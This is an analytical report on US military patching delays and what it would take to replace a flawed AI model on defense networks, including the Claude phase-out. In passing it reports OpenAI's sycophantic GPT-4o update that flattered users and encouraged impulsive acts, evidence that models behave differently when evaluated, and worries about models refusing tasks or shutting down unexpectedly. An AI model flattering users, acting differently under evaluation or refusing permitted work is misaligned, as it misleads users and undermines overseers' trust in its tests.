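The longest delays in the audits seem to come from causes unrelated to the amount of patching needed, such as confusion over who is responsible. Officials at all seven sites of the Global Command and Control System–Joint thought that security was DISA's job, and a Navy official thought the service had to find flaws but not fix them. A faster installation tool would not have helped in either case, because nobody had taken on the job of using it. Assigning the work to a named person takes little effort and could remove months of delay.

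### How the delays add up

A simple formula shows which improvements save the most time:

total delay = fixed time + (approvals × days per approval) + (machines ÷ machines patched per day)

Suppose a component needs 10 days to learn of a flaw, receive the order and test the patch. Four officials then approve the change in turn, taking 5 days each, and administrators patch 3,000 machines at 300 a day. The total is 10 + 20 + 10, or 40 days. A tool that installs patches ten times as fast would save 9 days. Dropping two of the four approvals would save 10 days without any new technology.

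Approvals can also run in parallel, as when each system has its own authorizing official. The department then finishes only when the last official acts. If 50 officials each have a 95 percent chance of acting by the mitigation date, and their delays are unrelated, the chance that all 50 do so is 0.95 to the 50th power, or less than 8 percent. The department would therefore usually have at least one overdue system, even if nearly every official acted on time.

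### The case for caution

Some of this delay protects the people who use the network. In his September 2026 speech, Stanton said that the military could no longer put off patches, and complained that it had never treated its networks as weapon systems, although everyone understood the readiness of a tank or a ship. But he also described an infantryman with a software-defined radio at the far end of the circuit, Lawrence reported. Stanton said he could not accept the risk of "severing communications while we've got troops in contact" if an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own) changed the network's configuration in a way he didn't understand.

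That remark was about AI agents, but a patch can also cut a soldier's radio link. The two positions are compatible if administrators can understand a change quickly. Stanton suggested using digital twins, which are working copies of a system, to forecast the effects of an agent's actions. Administrators could test patches on the same copies.

The best-known faulty update came from the security company CrowdStrike on July 19, 2024. It crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. The update gave CrowdStrike's software new information about threats to look for, rather than repairing a flaw. The company withdrew it in about 80 minutes, but many crashed machines could not download the correction, and administrators had to repair them by hand. At 15 minutes each, repairing 3,000 machines would take 750 hours of work.

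Security chiefs told Fortune (2024) that they let updates through with little testing because updates can arrive several times a day, and that many organizations install them automatically to avoid leaving gaps. A security chief at a New York law firm called this "a really difficult conundrum" because nobody could keep up with the number of updates.

In one military example, the National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, lost the use of its classified internal network, NSANet, on Tuesday, November 17, 2026. Tucker and Toropin (2026), in *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down*, reported that the agency attributed the trouble to "scheduled routine maintenance" and said its mission-critical capabilities still worked. According to CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability*, the director of national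 intelligence, Jay Clayton, and several other sources said the outage stemmed from the patching of flaws in the programming language PHP. The network appeared to be working again by that Friday, according to people familiar with the matter cited in DiMolfetta (2026), *Outage of NSA's classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say*.

It is less clear whether haste caused the outage. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Washington Sun report that the NSA and bank executives had privately told members of Congress that rushed fixes overwhelmed their systems. In its public statement, the NSA described scheduled work, which doesn't sound rushed. CISA had given civilian agencies until October 29 to deal with PHP flaws that attackers were using. That deadline did not apply to the NSA, but if the agency was patching the same flaws, it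 was still at work 19 days after October 29.

Several other large outages happened within days of the NSA's. Officials blamed many of them on maintenance and upgrades, but these outages are poor evidence of how often patches fail. ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that the Federal Aviation Administration halted all US flights on November 13 after workers replacing copper wire with fiber-optic cable flooded an older system with data. JPMorgan Chase blamed its outage on a software bug. Vasant Dhar, a data science professor at New York University, told ABC News that nobody had fully explained the outages. Successful patches also don't make the news, so a list of outages can't be used to calculate what share of patches cause one.

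Former security officials and others have warned that pressure to fix flaws quickly can raise the risk of downtime (DiMolfetta, *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems*, 2026). How long testing should take depends on the odds of an outage and of a break-in. Suppose that 1 patch in 100 would take down a communications system, and that a week of testing catches 80 percent of these faulty patches. Testing prevents 0.8 outages per 100 patches. If attackers have a 0.1 percent chance per day of using an unpatched flaw, the week's wait allows about 0.7 break-ins per 100 patches. If an outage and a break-in do equal harm, the testing is barely worthwhile.

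Now suppose attackers become ten times as fast. The same week allows about 7 break-ins, and testing is worthwhile only if an outage does about nine times as much harm as a break-in. That could easily be true of a radio link in combat, but it is unlikely for an office file server. These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have good estimates of the real ones, but the example suggests that faster attacks should shorten testing on most machines without eliminating it on the few where an outage could kill someone.

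### Emergency orders for Log4j and Ivanti

Emergency orders can shorten the whole sequence to days. In December 2021, researchers disclosed a flaw in Log4j, free software for recording events that programmers had built into many products. CISA issued an emergency directive on December 17 that gave civilian agencies until December 23 to update, protect or remove affected software on systems that accept data from the internet.

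Administrators often found it harder to locate Log4j on their systems than to patch it. An ordinary inventory lists products but not the components inside them, so an administrator could run Log4j without knowing it. The developers' first fix was also incomplete, so anyone who installed it on the first day had to patch again when further versions came out that month.

Agencies could respond faster to the Ivanti flaws in early 2024 because they did not have to wait for a patch. On January 31, CISA ordered civilian agencies to disconnect every copy of two Ivanti products by the end of February 2. They could reconnect a device only after resetting, rebuilding and upgrading it. The military had its own emergency orders, and the network areas the inspector general examined generally followed them.

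Several things probably made the Ivanti deadline realistic. Remote-access devices sit at the edge of a network, so an organization usually has few of them and knows where they are. One order covered everyone, so local officials had little to decide. Unplugging a device also doesn't require testing new software, although remote workers may lose their connection.

An order to unplug a product applies equally to every owner and takes effect before anyone is late. To disconnect a single unit that has missed a deadline, Cyber Command must decide that the unit's excuse is inadequate and that its mission can do without the system, which is harder to do in two days.

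Agencies could comply with either of CISA's emergency orders without installing a patch. Taking a flawed AI model out of use could likewise be much quicker than installing its replacement.

### The flood of flaws in 2026

In 2026, AI systems began finding large numbers of flaws, and software companies released far more fixes. Microsoft's monthly update for October fixed a record of about 1,400 flaws, up from about 170 a year earlier, Stanciuc reported. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 in November, according to The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026), which cites the security company Qualys.

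Microsoft fixed about eight times as many flaws in October as a year earlier, and nearly twenty times as many in November. The increase was larger in November, even though Microsoft fixed fewer flaws that month, because the year before it had fixed far fewer in November than in October. Over the two months, it fixed about 11 times as many flaws as a year earlier. This is close to the tenfold rise that Stanton described, though he was counting zero-day flaws across the whole industry. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, also said that AI was helping organizations find ten times as many vulnerabilities.

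Ten times as many fixes can add more work to testing than to installation. Microsoft combines many fixes in one update, so an administrator may still install one package a month on each computer. But a package that changes 1,200 things has more ways to break a program than one that changes 60, and when something does break, it is harder to tell which change caused it.

Yuval Itzchakov of the company A Security told Reuters, in the Straits Times article, that emergency patches often go into core infrastructure within hours and without a full test cycle. These patches change parts that the rest of the system depends on, so the speed and scale of the changes can themselves cause failures. His company sells automated attack testing, so he has some commercial interest in the subject, but his account fits what officials said about the NSA outage.

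Arun Sundararajan, a professor at New York University, told ABC News that detection had improved dramatically but correction had not sped up to match. Delays would then grow quickly. If 150 fixes arrive each month and a team can test only 100, the backlog reaches 600 after a year. The newest fix then waits six months to be tested, unless the team moves it ahead of others.

Choosing which fixes go first therefore matters more than before. Of about 100,000 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026, attackers were known to have used 1,363, or 1.4 percent, according to Josh Bressers of the security company VulnCheck. A team that could identify those in advance would have a manageable job, but attackers choose their targets after the flaws become public. The count also leaves out attacks that nobody noticed.

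Chris Butera of CISA told AFCEA that defenders could no longer take weeks to patch systems that attackers can exploit autonomously. The civilian order on PHP applied this in October, and the NSA's outage followed in November. One outage doesn't show that patching PHP quickly was wrong, because an intruder on NSANet could have done far more lasting damage than a few days without the network.

### Automation and a more uniform network

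The military wants AI to speed up defense as well. Under a program called Project Griffin, the Army plans to have AI agents read data from its network sensors and take defensive actions automatically. But these agents are also software that someone has to patch, and Army officials worry about their flaws. *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* (2026) reports one official saying that vulnerable agents roaming the network would leave the Army more exposed.

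Army Cyber Command set up a separate team, Task Force Lexington, in April 2026. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) describes how the team trains agents in an isolated test environment and gradually lets them work on the Army's part of the military network. Human operators check an agent's work and retrain it before moving on to the next task. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads the command, said in October that none of its agents had strayed. He intends to loosen their limits step by step.

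The agents' roles so far include analyst and data engineer, and neither program's stated purpose is to install patches. If the Army did give agents that job, they could reduce the delays that grow with the number of machines, such as the time spent searching 15,000 computers for a flawed program. Human checks would still take time. In the invented 40-day case, an agent that installed patches instantly would still leave 30 days of delay, and an extra human review of its work could take up much of the 10 days saved.

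Stanton has put more emphasis on making the network uniform. In November 2026 he said that the military could not move at the speed it needs without a standard architecture (Harper, 2026, *DISA boss highlights need for training, standardization to prepare for new era*). With standard equipment, administrators would have to test each patch on fewer setups. A common network could also require fewer separate approvals, if one official became responsible for systems that many commands now run themselves.

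DISA already plans to consolidate the combatant commands' common-use technology, on both the unclassified and the Secret network, onto a single network called DoDNet by the end of fiscal year 2028 (September 30, 2028), as Harper reported in *DISA issues additional notice to industry for massive migration of combatant commands* (2026). The commands may therefore spend nearly two more years patching a mixture of old and new systems. Once they have moved, a good patch should reach them sooner, but a faulty one could disrupt several commands at once. DISA could limit that risk by updating a small group of machines first and waiting a day or two before updating the rest.

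## What replacing an AI model on a military network involves

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, gets most of its behavior from its weights, a file of numbers that the developer sets by training the model on huge amounts of text. Other software loads the weights, gives the model written instructions, filters its inputs and outputs, and connects it to databases and tools. Fixing a flawed model can mean changing any of these parts, and some take much longer to change than others.

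### Five ways to fix a model

Suppose a model that summarizes intelligence reports sometimes leaves out the word "not." The people responsible for it have five options.

The quickest repair is to change the model's instructions or filters. An administrator could tell it to quote every negative statement word for word, or add a filter that compares each summary with the original. This can take minutes, but the weights stay the same, so the model may still make the mistake when a report uses unusual wording. In the terms of the department's 2020 instruction, this is closer to mitigation than to remediation.

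If a recent update introduced the flaw, administrators could restore the earlier version. This would require a copy of the old weights and would bring back any flaws the update had fixed.

The developer could also train the model further and supply a new version. Or the department could switch to another vendor's model, which probably doesn't have the same flaw but may well have others.

Finally, administrators could switch the model off. That stops the bad summaries at once, and analysts go back to reading the reports themselves.

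Replacing an AI model means running a different model in its place, which can be an earlier version, a retrained version or another vendor's model. Changing the model's instructions or just switching it off does not count as replacement.

### Who controls the weights

The location of the weights determines which of these options the department has and who can carry them out. A vendor may keep the weights on its own servers and let customers query the model over the internet. A cloud company may run the model in a government region, a separate set of data centers that can be cut off from the internet for classified work. The weights may also be stored on local hardware in an isolated enclave. The table's entries are inferences from who holds the weights in each arrangement.

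| | Vendor's own servers | Government cloud region | Isolated enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change instructions or filters | The vendor or the customer does it | The department or its contractor does it | Local administrators do it |
| Return to an earlier version | The vendor does it | The cloud company or contractor does it, if it kept an approved copy | Local administrators do it, if they kept the old weights |
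| Install a retrained version | The vendor does it | The vendor supplies it, and others test and install it | Someone carries in the new weights |
| Move to another vendor | The customer redirects its software | Quick only if the region already holds an approved alternative | Someone carries in weights that the local hardware can run |
| Switch it off | The vendor or the customer does it | The department, cloud company or contractor does it | Local administrators do it at every site |

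The best public evidence on the government cloud comes from a lawsuit by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) relied on evidence from Anthropic that the government did not rebut. According to that evidence, Anthropic only supplies the model, either to the department or to a main contractor. Once the model is running, Anthropic cannot access it, alter it, shut it down or see what users ask it. The model also doesn't change on its own.

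A vendor in this position could warn the department about a flaw but couldn't fix it. The vendor might also be slow to learn about flaws. The version of Claude made for national security users records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic can't see the scores.

The department had originally argued the opposite, that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The government later backed away from the claim that Anthropic had secret access. In a separate case, a federal appeals court in Washington still took seriously the risk of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly," according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The two courts may have had different failures in mind. A vendor with no remote access could still have trained a model, before delivery, to refuse certain tasks.

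According to its evidence, Anthropic cannot update a Claude model the way a software patch may change a few lines of a program. It has to train a new model that completely replaces the old one. Some other models accept adapters, small files of extra weights that adjust a model's behavior without replacing it.

File size matters little in a data center but a great deal in an enclave or on a ship. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte. Sending it over the 256-kilobit satellite link in the earlier shipboard example would take almost a year, while a small model of 8 gigabytes would take about three days. A ship would need either a small model or a delivery by hand.

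### Which models run on classified networks

Claude was the first large language model approved for the military's classified networks. According to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Anthropic met the Pentagon's requirements in late 2024, and the data-analysis company Palantir hosted Claude inside secure military networks. Since March 2025, the Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users, through partners such as Palantir.

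By September 2026, users of the Maven Smart System, Palantir's platform for intelligence analysis and targeting, had versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok, according to Emil Michael, the under secretary who oversees the department's AI work (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). MeriTalk reported that Michael also said the department was putting OpenAI's models and Google's Gemini on classified networks.

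Officials usually say "classified" without specifying Secret or Top Secret, so it is hard to tell whether each of the newer models runs on SIPRNet or JWICS. It is also unclear who can update them, because Judge Lin's findings concern only Anthropic. OpenAI, Google and xAI may have agreed to different arrangements. OpenAI and the department reportedly agreed on a "safety layer" for OpenAI's models. If that layer is separate from the weights, someone could change it without replacing the model, but the court record doesn't establish who could do so.

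Unclassified work has its own platform, GenAI.mil. Vincent reported in September that ChatGPT and Grok had recently become available there. One official complained that GenAI.mil had no API, a connection that lets other software use a model. The lack of an API limits what people can do with the platform, but it should make the models easier to replace because fewer tools depend on them.

### Update lag and the 30-day target

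The update lag is the time from a model's public release to its availability on a government network. Two early cases give a rough idea of its length. OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14, 2023, and Bloomberg reported that Microsoft put it into an isolated Top Secret cloud in early May 2024, nearly 14 months later. The intelligence agencies still had to test and accredit it at that point. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet on June 20, 2024. On November 7, 140 days later, Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon announced that defense and intelligence agencies could use the Claude 3 and 3.5 models in a Palantir environment accredited for Secret data.

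Both figures probably overstate how long a later update would take. Each comes from one of the first installations of its kind, so the companies had to build and accredit the service as well as deliver the model. Two cases are also too few to establish a typical lag, and both are more than two years old, while vendors now release new models every few months.

In January 2026 the department set itself a much faster target of being able to deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release. In an AI strategy memo, it told its Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange deliveries with vendors to meet that target, and made vendors' ability to support it a main criterion for buying models (Department of War, 2026). The memo also called for modular systems whose parts can be swapped quickly, and created a monthly board that could waive requirements not set by law.

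The department appears to have published no figures on whether it meets the target. A proper test would compare release dates with deployment dates for vendors already on its networks. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, described the use of xAI's Grok on classified and unclassified networks as planned in January, and Michael described people using it on Maven in September. Grok therefore took up to eight months to come into use, but xAI was new to those networks, so this doesn't show how quickly it can deliver its next version.

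The memo also does not define "deployed," so the department could meet the target by putting a new model on one network while other units continue to use the old one. It sets no deadline for removing flawed models.

Secretary of War Pete Hegseth, who signed it, wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment," meaning the risks of a model that doesn't do what its users intend.

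### How OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update

A vendor that controls its own servers can replace a model in about a day. OpenAI described one case in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). On April 24 and 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users were using. The new version was too eager to please users. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

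By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had decided the behavior was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the model's instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. OpenAI removed the bad update from a service with some 500 million weekly users within about five days of first releasing it.

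OpenAI used the two quickest repairs that keep a model in service. It still had the old weights, it didn't need anyone else's approval, and its customers had nothing to install. None of these three conditions is guaranteed in an enclave.

A network that took the full 30 days to install the update would have avoided it, because OpenAI would have withdrawn it weeks earlier. Slow delivery protects users from flaws that other people discover quickly, but it also prolongs their exposure to flaws in the model they already have.

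### The removal of Claude from Pentagon systems

The department's largest known replacement of an AI model took about seven months and began with a contract dispute, not a technical flaw. The department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. On February 27, 2026, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave agencies that relied on them, including the department, six months to do so. Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk.

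On March 5 the department's chief information officer gave components 180 days, or until September 1, to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks. MeriTalk later gave the deadline as September 29. The Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to finish by September 1. TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026) described that date as earlier than the Pentagon's, so the department may have extended its deadline.

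The courts disagreed about whether the government's actions were legal, but they never required the department to keep Claude. Judge Lin blocked the measures on March 26 but left the department free to change vendors. On April 8, the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a designation made under a different law. Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27, and the appeals court ruled 2–1 for the department on September 25. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the case was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

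Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported on June 8 that the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. That month Michael said it had completed about two-thirds of the transition. On September 10, 195 days after the president's order, Michael said the transition was about 90 percent complete on classified systems and that he expected it to be finished by the end of the month. He did not explain what the percentages counted, so the last 10 percent could have been a few important systems or many small ones.

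On October 5 the BBC reported that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products, in a story that Prensa Libre republished as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). The report came 220 days after the order, about five weeks after the September 1 deadline and six days after the later one. A Korean account of the BBC story, 정's *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (2026), attributed the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude.

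Accounts conflict on how long the military kept using Claude. Michael said in September that all work on Maven had moved to other models "months ago." But several sources told the BBC that the military was still using Claude to analyze intelligence in early October, including for operations against Iran (吳, 2026, *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具*). Both could be true if that work took place outside Maven, or if some units kept Claude as a backup.

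The 220 days are not a good estimate of how long the department would take to remove a dangerous model, because officials had little safety reason to hurry and some hoped the dispute would end. In a Reuters report of March 19, 2026, carried by the radio station WDEZ, a Pentagon technologist said some staff were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still building automated tasks with Claude. The government was also still interested in Anthropic's newest model, Mythos. News reports cited by Judge Lin indicated that the National Security Agency, which is part of the department, began deploying it around April, during the phase-out.

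Civilian agencies can shut off a model much faster. The General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on its shared AI platform on February 27, the day of the order, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude. The Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access on March 3. The Department of Homeland Security's leadership ordered firewall blocks to keep all its users off Anthropic's tools.

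These agencies mostly had to cut off access, whereas the military also wanted a replacement, which partly explains why it took longer. The military could presumably have cut off many of its own users just as quickly if it had been willing to go without Claude during a war.

### Testing a new model

Someone close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping the models themselves was simple, and the magazine said a swap takes minutes. Much of the remaining time goes to approval. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, said even a minor software change at the Pentagon can be "excruciating."

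Administrators test an ordinary patch mainly to find out whether existing programs still work, for example whether a mail server still delivers mail. A new model needs broader tests because any of its answers may differ from the old model's. It may summarize the same report differently, refuse a request that the old model accepted, or invent a fact.

According to Anthropic's evidence, cloud companies and the department both test each new Claude model before anyone uses it in operations. They give it prompts that imitate real work, then compare its answers with those of earlier models and people. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these tests.

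Detecting rare failures requires many tests. If a model gets 1 answer in 1,000 badly wrong, there is a 5 percent chance that it will pass 3,000 randomly chosen tests without a single failure. Testers therefore need about 3,000 good answers in a row to be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. At two minutes per answer, a person would need 100 hours to check them. Testing twenty different uses of the model would take 2,000 hours, unless software can check some of the answers. The tests also have to resemble the real work to give a reliable estimate of the failure rate.

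Testers can miss a flaw even when they have plenty of data, as happened with OpenAI's GPT-4o update. The update did well on standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway.

Returning to an earlier version requires less testing because testers have already approved it and users know its weaknesses. A model from a new vendor requires the most testing, and its software also has to pass a security review. Joe Saunders, who runs the contractor RunSafe Security, predicted in March that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. The department says it moved most of its classified work in less than seven months, so his forecast was too pessimistic for much of the transition. Reusing platforms that already had approval,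 such as Maven, may have saved time.

The Army is trying to shorten the security review. *Army to launch Project Gatekeeper* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that getting a vendor's software onto Army networks has taken days, weeks or, for some larger programs, months. The project, which the Army planned to start on October 23, uses AI to scan code, and officials hope to approve the code within minutes. Scanning code for security flaws won't reveal whether a model misreads intelligence reports, so testing the model's behavior would still take time.

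Under a department-wide instruction that took effect on September 8, 2026, components must set requirements for each use of an AI system, verify the system's performance before deploying it and keep monitoring it afterward (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). A unit with many different uses would find it difficult to do this well within 30 days of a model's release, though components could share results where their uses overlap.

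### Rebuilding prompts, tools and habits

People who work with a model for months learn which wording gets a good answer, then put that wording into automated tasks. A different model may respond differently to the same wording, so someone has to check each task and often rewrite it.

Two people familiar with Maven told Reuters that it contained many prompts and automated tasks built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. One of them said Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software. Developers elsewhere in the department expected to lose agents they had created to search large amounts of data. In the meantime, some staff went back to searching data by hand in Microsoft Excel.

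Suppose a unit has 40 automated tasks, and one developer needs two days to check and repair each. The work would take that developer 80 working days, or about four months, even if installing the new model took ten minutes. Four developers could finish in a month. A retrained version from the same vendor would probably break fewer of these tasks than a competitor's model, and returning to the previous version would probably break even fewer.

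Users also have to learn what the new model gets wrong. Kahn, who studies automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine too much), worries that people will keep checking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement makes different ones. Kahn expects the risk to be somewhat higher in the early stages of a change. The heaviest users would be most affected, because they had adapted their work most closely to Claude.

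Accounts differ on whether the replacements were worse than Claude. In March an IT contractor told Reuters that Claude was the best model and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. In September Michael said that Maven users liked the newer ChatGPT versions much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than both. Michael was responsible for the transition, so he had reason to praise it, but the vendors may also have improved their models in those six months.

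Michael also said depending on a single model had been a mistake and that the department now wanted several. If administrators kept two approved models on the same platform and tested important tasks on both, they could switch between them without waiting for a new security review or rebuilding every task. This would require paying for and maintaining a second set of prompts that might never be used.

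Replacing a flawed model doesn't correct the work the model has already done. Pentagon developers used Claude Code widely, and any software they wrote with it stays in use after Claude is removed. If a model tended to write insecure code, administrators would have to find and repair that code separately. The September instruction should make this easier, because software teams must now record which models and versions they used to write or test their programs. Code written before September 8 may have no such record.

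## Whether the patch record predicts how fast a model could be replaced

The argument that the department would be slow to replace a flawed AI model has five premises:

1. The delays that auditors found are typical of the department.
2. Those delays come from how the institution works, not from anything peculiar to patches.
3. AI models pass through the same institution.
4. A safe version of the model is ready to install.
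5. Nobody uses a quicker remedy, such as switching the model off.

If all five are true, replacement would be slow and would miss some copies. It would take even longer if no safe version were ready, because someone would have to make one first. Officials could end the danger much sooner by switching the model off, even if the replacement arrived no faster.

### How typical the audited delays are

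Auditors found late repairs in three military services, at DISA and at a combatant command, and on both classified and ordinary networks. System owners outside the military are often late too. *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* (Schneier on Security, 2026) notes that many systems can't be patched and many others never are. It also says Mozilla used Anthropic's Mythos model to find 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox, all since fixed. Software makers can fix flaws quickly and still leave customers exposed, because each customer has to install the update.

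But the inspector general often chose sites because they had serious flaws, and an auditor who visits once will mostly see slow repairs. The emergency orders on Ivanti's products may be a better guide to how the department would treat a dangerous model. The organizations that auditors reviewed mostly followed those orders.

The audits are good evidence that some machines stay unpatched for a very long time, but they provide little evidence about the typical machine. The long delays on some machines are enough to support the argument's prediction that the department would miss some copies of a flawed model. The argument also predicts that most copies would stay in use for months, but that depends on the typical delay being long, and the public record contains almost no evidence that it is.

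### Institutional and technical causes

Some of the worst delays had mainly administrative causes. Officials thought another organization was responsible, changed jobs without handing over their records, or reported repairs that nobody had made. All of this could happen with an AI model. For example, two offices could each assume that the other had ordered the model's removal from an enclave.

Other delays come from the number of patches that administrators have to test. A flawed model would be a single item, and a senior official would probably order its replacement. Treating a job as a special project can cut the time it takes from months in a queue to days.

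Replacing a model also involves delays that patching doesn't. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) describes programs that process a model's stored output and depend on it following a certain pattern. Engineers had to run the old version alongside the new one until the new one had produced enough data, so flaws in models often lasted a long time. The same might happen on a military network with a program that ranks intelligence reports by a model's scores. If the new model generally gives higher scores, analysts can't mix them with the old ones, so they have a reason to keep the flawed model for a while. Replacing a model could therefore take longer than the patch record suggests, though it could also be faster.

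### The route a model takes onto the network

New AI products have met similar delays. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting before it received a Top Secret facility clearance. Former Pentagon official Lauren Kahn told Scientific American that even installing Microsoft Office there "takes months and months and months." In June 2026, Konkel and Kelley (2026), in *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says*, reported that OpenAI expected ChatGPT to join the Pentagon's unclassified AI platform in early July. It arrived seven to nine weeks late, on August 31, after months of security testing, according to Tucker (2026) in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*.

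These examples all involve vendors arriving for the first time, and a vendor doesn't need a new facility clearance for each version. The department also wants a faster route for models and has set a 30-day target for new releases.

Frequent releases may help too. At a hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas said that AI "three months from now will be totally different from the AI of today," according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). If the military installs a new model every few months, administrators will already have practice when they need to replace one urgently.

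Components can also move at different speeds. The department's letter to Anthropic was dated March 4. Sixteen days later, on March 20, Colonel Arlon Smith, who directs the Marine Corps' Project Dynamis, said that the Marines would not use Claude in the Maven targeting system (Rozouvan and Barton, *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs as part*). Other parts of the military used Claude for months longer.

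A flawed model might not go through the alert program. The program covers flaws that an attacker could use, but a model that wrongly rates the importance of reports does harm without any attacker. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021) uses a broader definition, which covers conditions or behaviors that allow someone to violate a security policy. Even under that definition, a bad summary that nobody caused deliberately probably wouldn't count. If so, there would be no alert or compliance figure, and the replacement would avoid the program's paperwork but have no deadline unless an official set one separately.

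### Finding a safe version

The easiest replacement is a model that the department has already approved, such as an earlier version or another vendor's product. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, proposes tools that would automatically restore a system from a saved copy known to be safe. NVIDIA's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), also lists returning to a previous version as a response to misuse.

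Reverting to an earlier version of the model works only if the fault is recent. If testers missed a fault for a year, the older versions probably have it too. A competitor's model may also have it if both companies trained on similar text.

In that case the vendor has to retrain the model, and retraining may not work. *Securing AI* (Lohn and Hoffman, 2022) describes a competition to protect image classifiers, programs that label pictures, from subtle changes meant to fool them. The winning entry needed extra training on more than a billion images. Its accuracy fell from 79 percent to 62 percent, and the changes still fooled it more than half the time. A repair can also create a different weakness. A defense that stops attackers from hiding a tank in a picture may help them make a tank appear where there is none. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) warns that there is rarely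 a guarantee that retraining won't introduce new vulnerabilities.

Lohn and Hoffman also report that OpenAI left a bug in GPT-3, an early language model, because retraining would have cost an estimated $4.6 million. That cost is a smaller obstacle for companies that now release new models every few months and can include a repair in the next one. It is still hard to prove that the repair worked. The Institute for Security and Technology notes evidence that models behave differently when someone is evaluating them, so a retrained model could pass its tests and still fail in use.

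Switching models takes time even when other vendors are available. In March 2026 Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month just to start moving away from the Anthropic products used for operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

### Switching the model off instead

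The military's use of Claude during the war with Iran is the best evidence that it would keep a flawed model running. *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the military used Claude there after the president's order to stop. McNamee reported that two sources told the Washington Post this would continue until a replacement was phased in. Claude was embedded in Maven, which was suggesting and ranking targets.

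But the order allowed six months, so the military wasn't defying it. More importantly, the dispute was about contract terms, and nobody had found that Claude was choosing the wrong targets. Even commanders who keep a model they trust might switch off a model they distrust. Several civilian agencies cut off access to Claude within days.

Industry has done this too. Microsoft suspended its chatbot Tay after an attack corrupted it, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020). The paper warns that suspension may not be possible for every system, especially those "deployed on the edge," meaning on equipment away from a central data center. A model aboard a ship would be deployed this way.

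Officials could also leave the model running and restrict it. *AIR* (2026) tested a method for AI agents that detects an incident, contains it, repairs the damage and then writes a rule to prevent a repeat. Without the rule-writing, incidents recurred significantly more often. Rules like these can reduce harm within hours, but they are based on failures someone has already seen.

The premise that nobody would use a quicker remedy is the weakest of the five. It is most plausible where a unit depends on the model in combat, has no second model and doesn't consider the fault very dangerous.

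### Published views on comparing AI flaws with software flaws

Writers who accept the comparison with patching mostly discuss procedure. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* expects organizations to combine fixes and mitigations "just as any other sector" does, and counts retiring a system as a fix. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) maps its steps onto NIST's standard cycle for computer security incidents, which runs from preparation through detection and containment to a final review. NVIDIA plans to use its existing security bulletin to warn other developers of severe AI hazards.

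Writers who reject the comparison mostly discuss the repair itself. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) contrasts ordinary software flaws, which have clear steps for fixing them, with flaws in models, which may require retraining, a new architecture or a different purpose for the system. According to *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, even defining a "patch" for a model is difficult, and some formal definitions have failed to guarantee that the flaw is gone. Lohn and Hoffman would put mitigation ahead of patching, reversing the usual order, and they expect users to take over much of the work from vendors.

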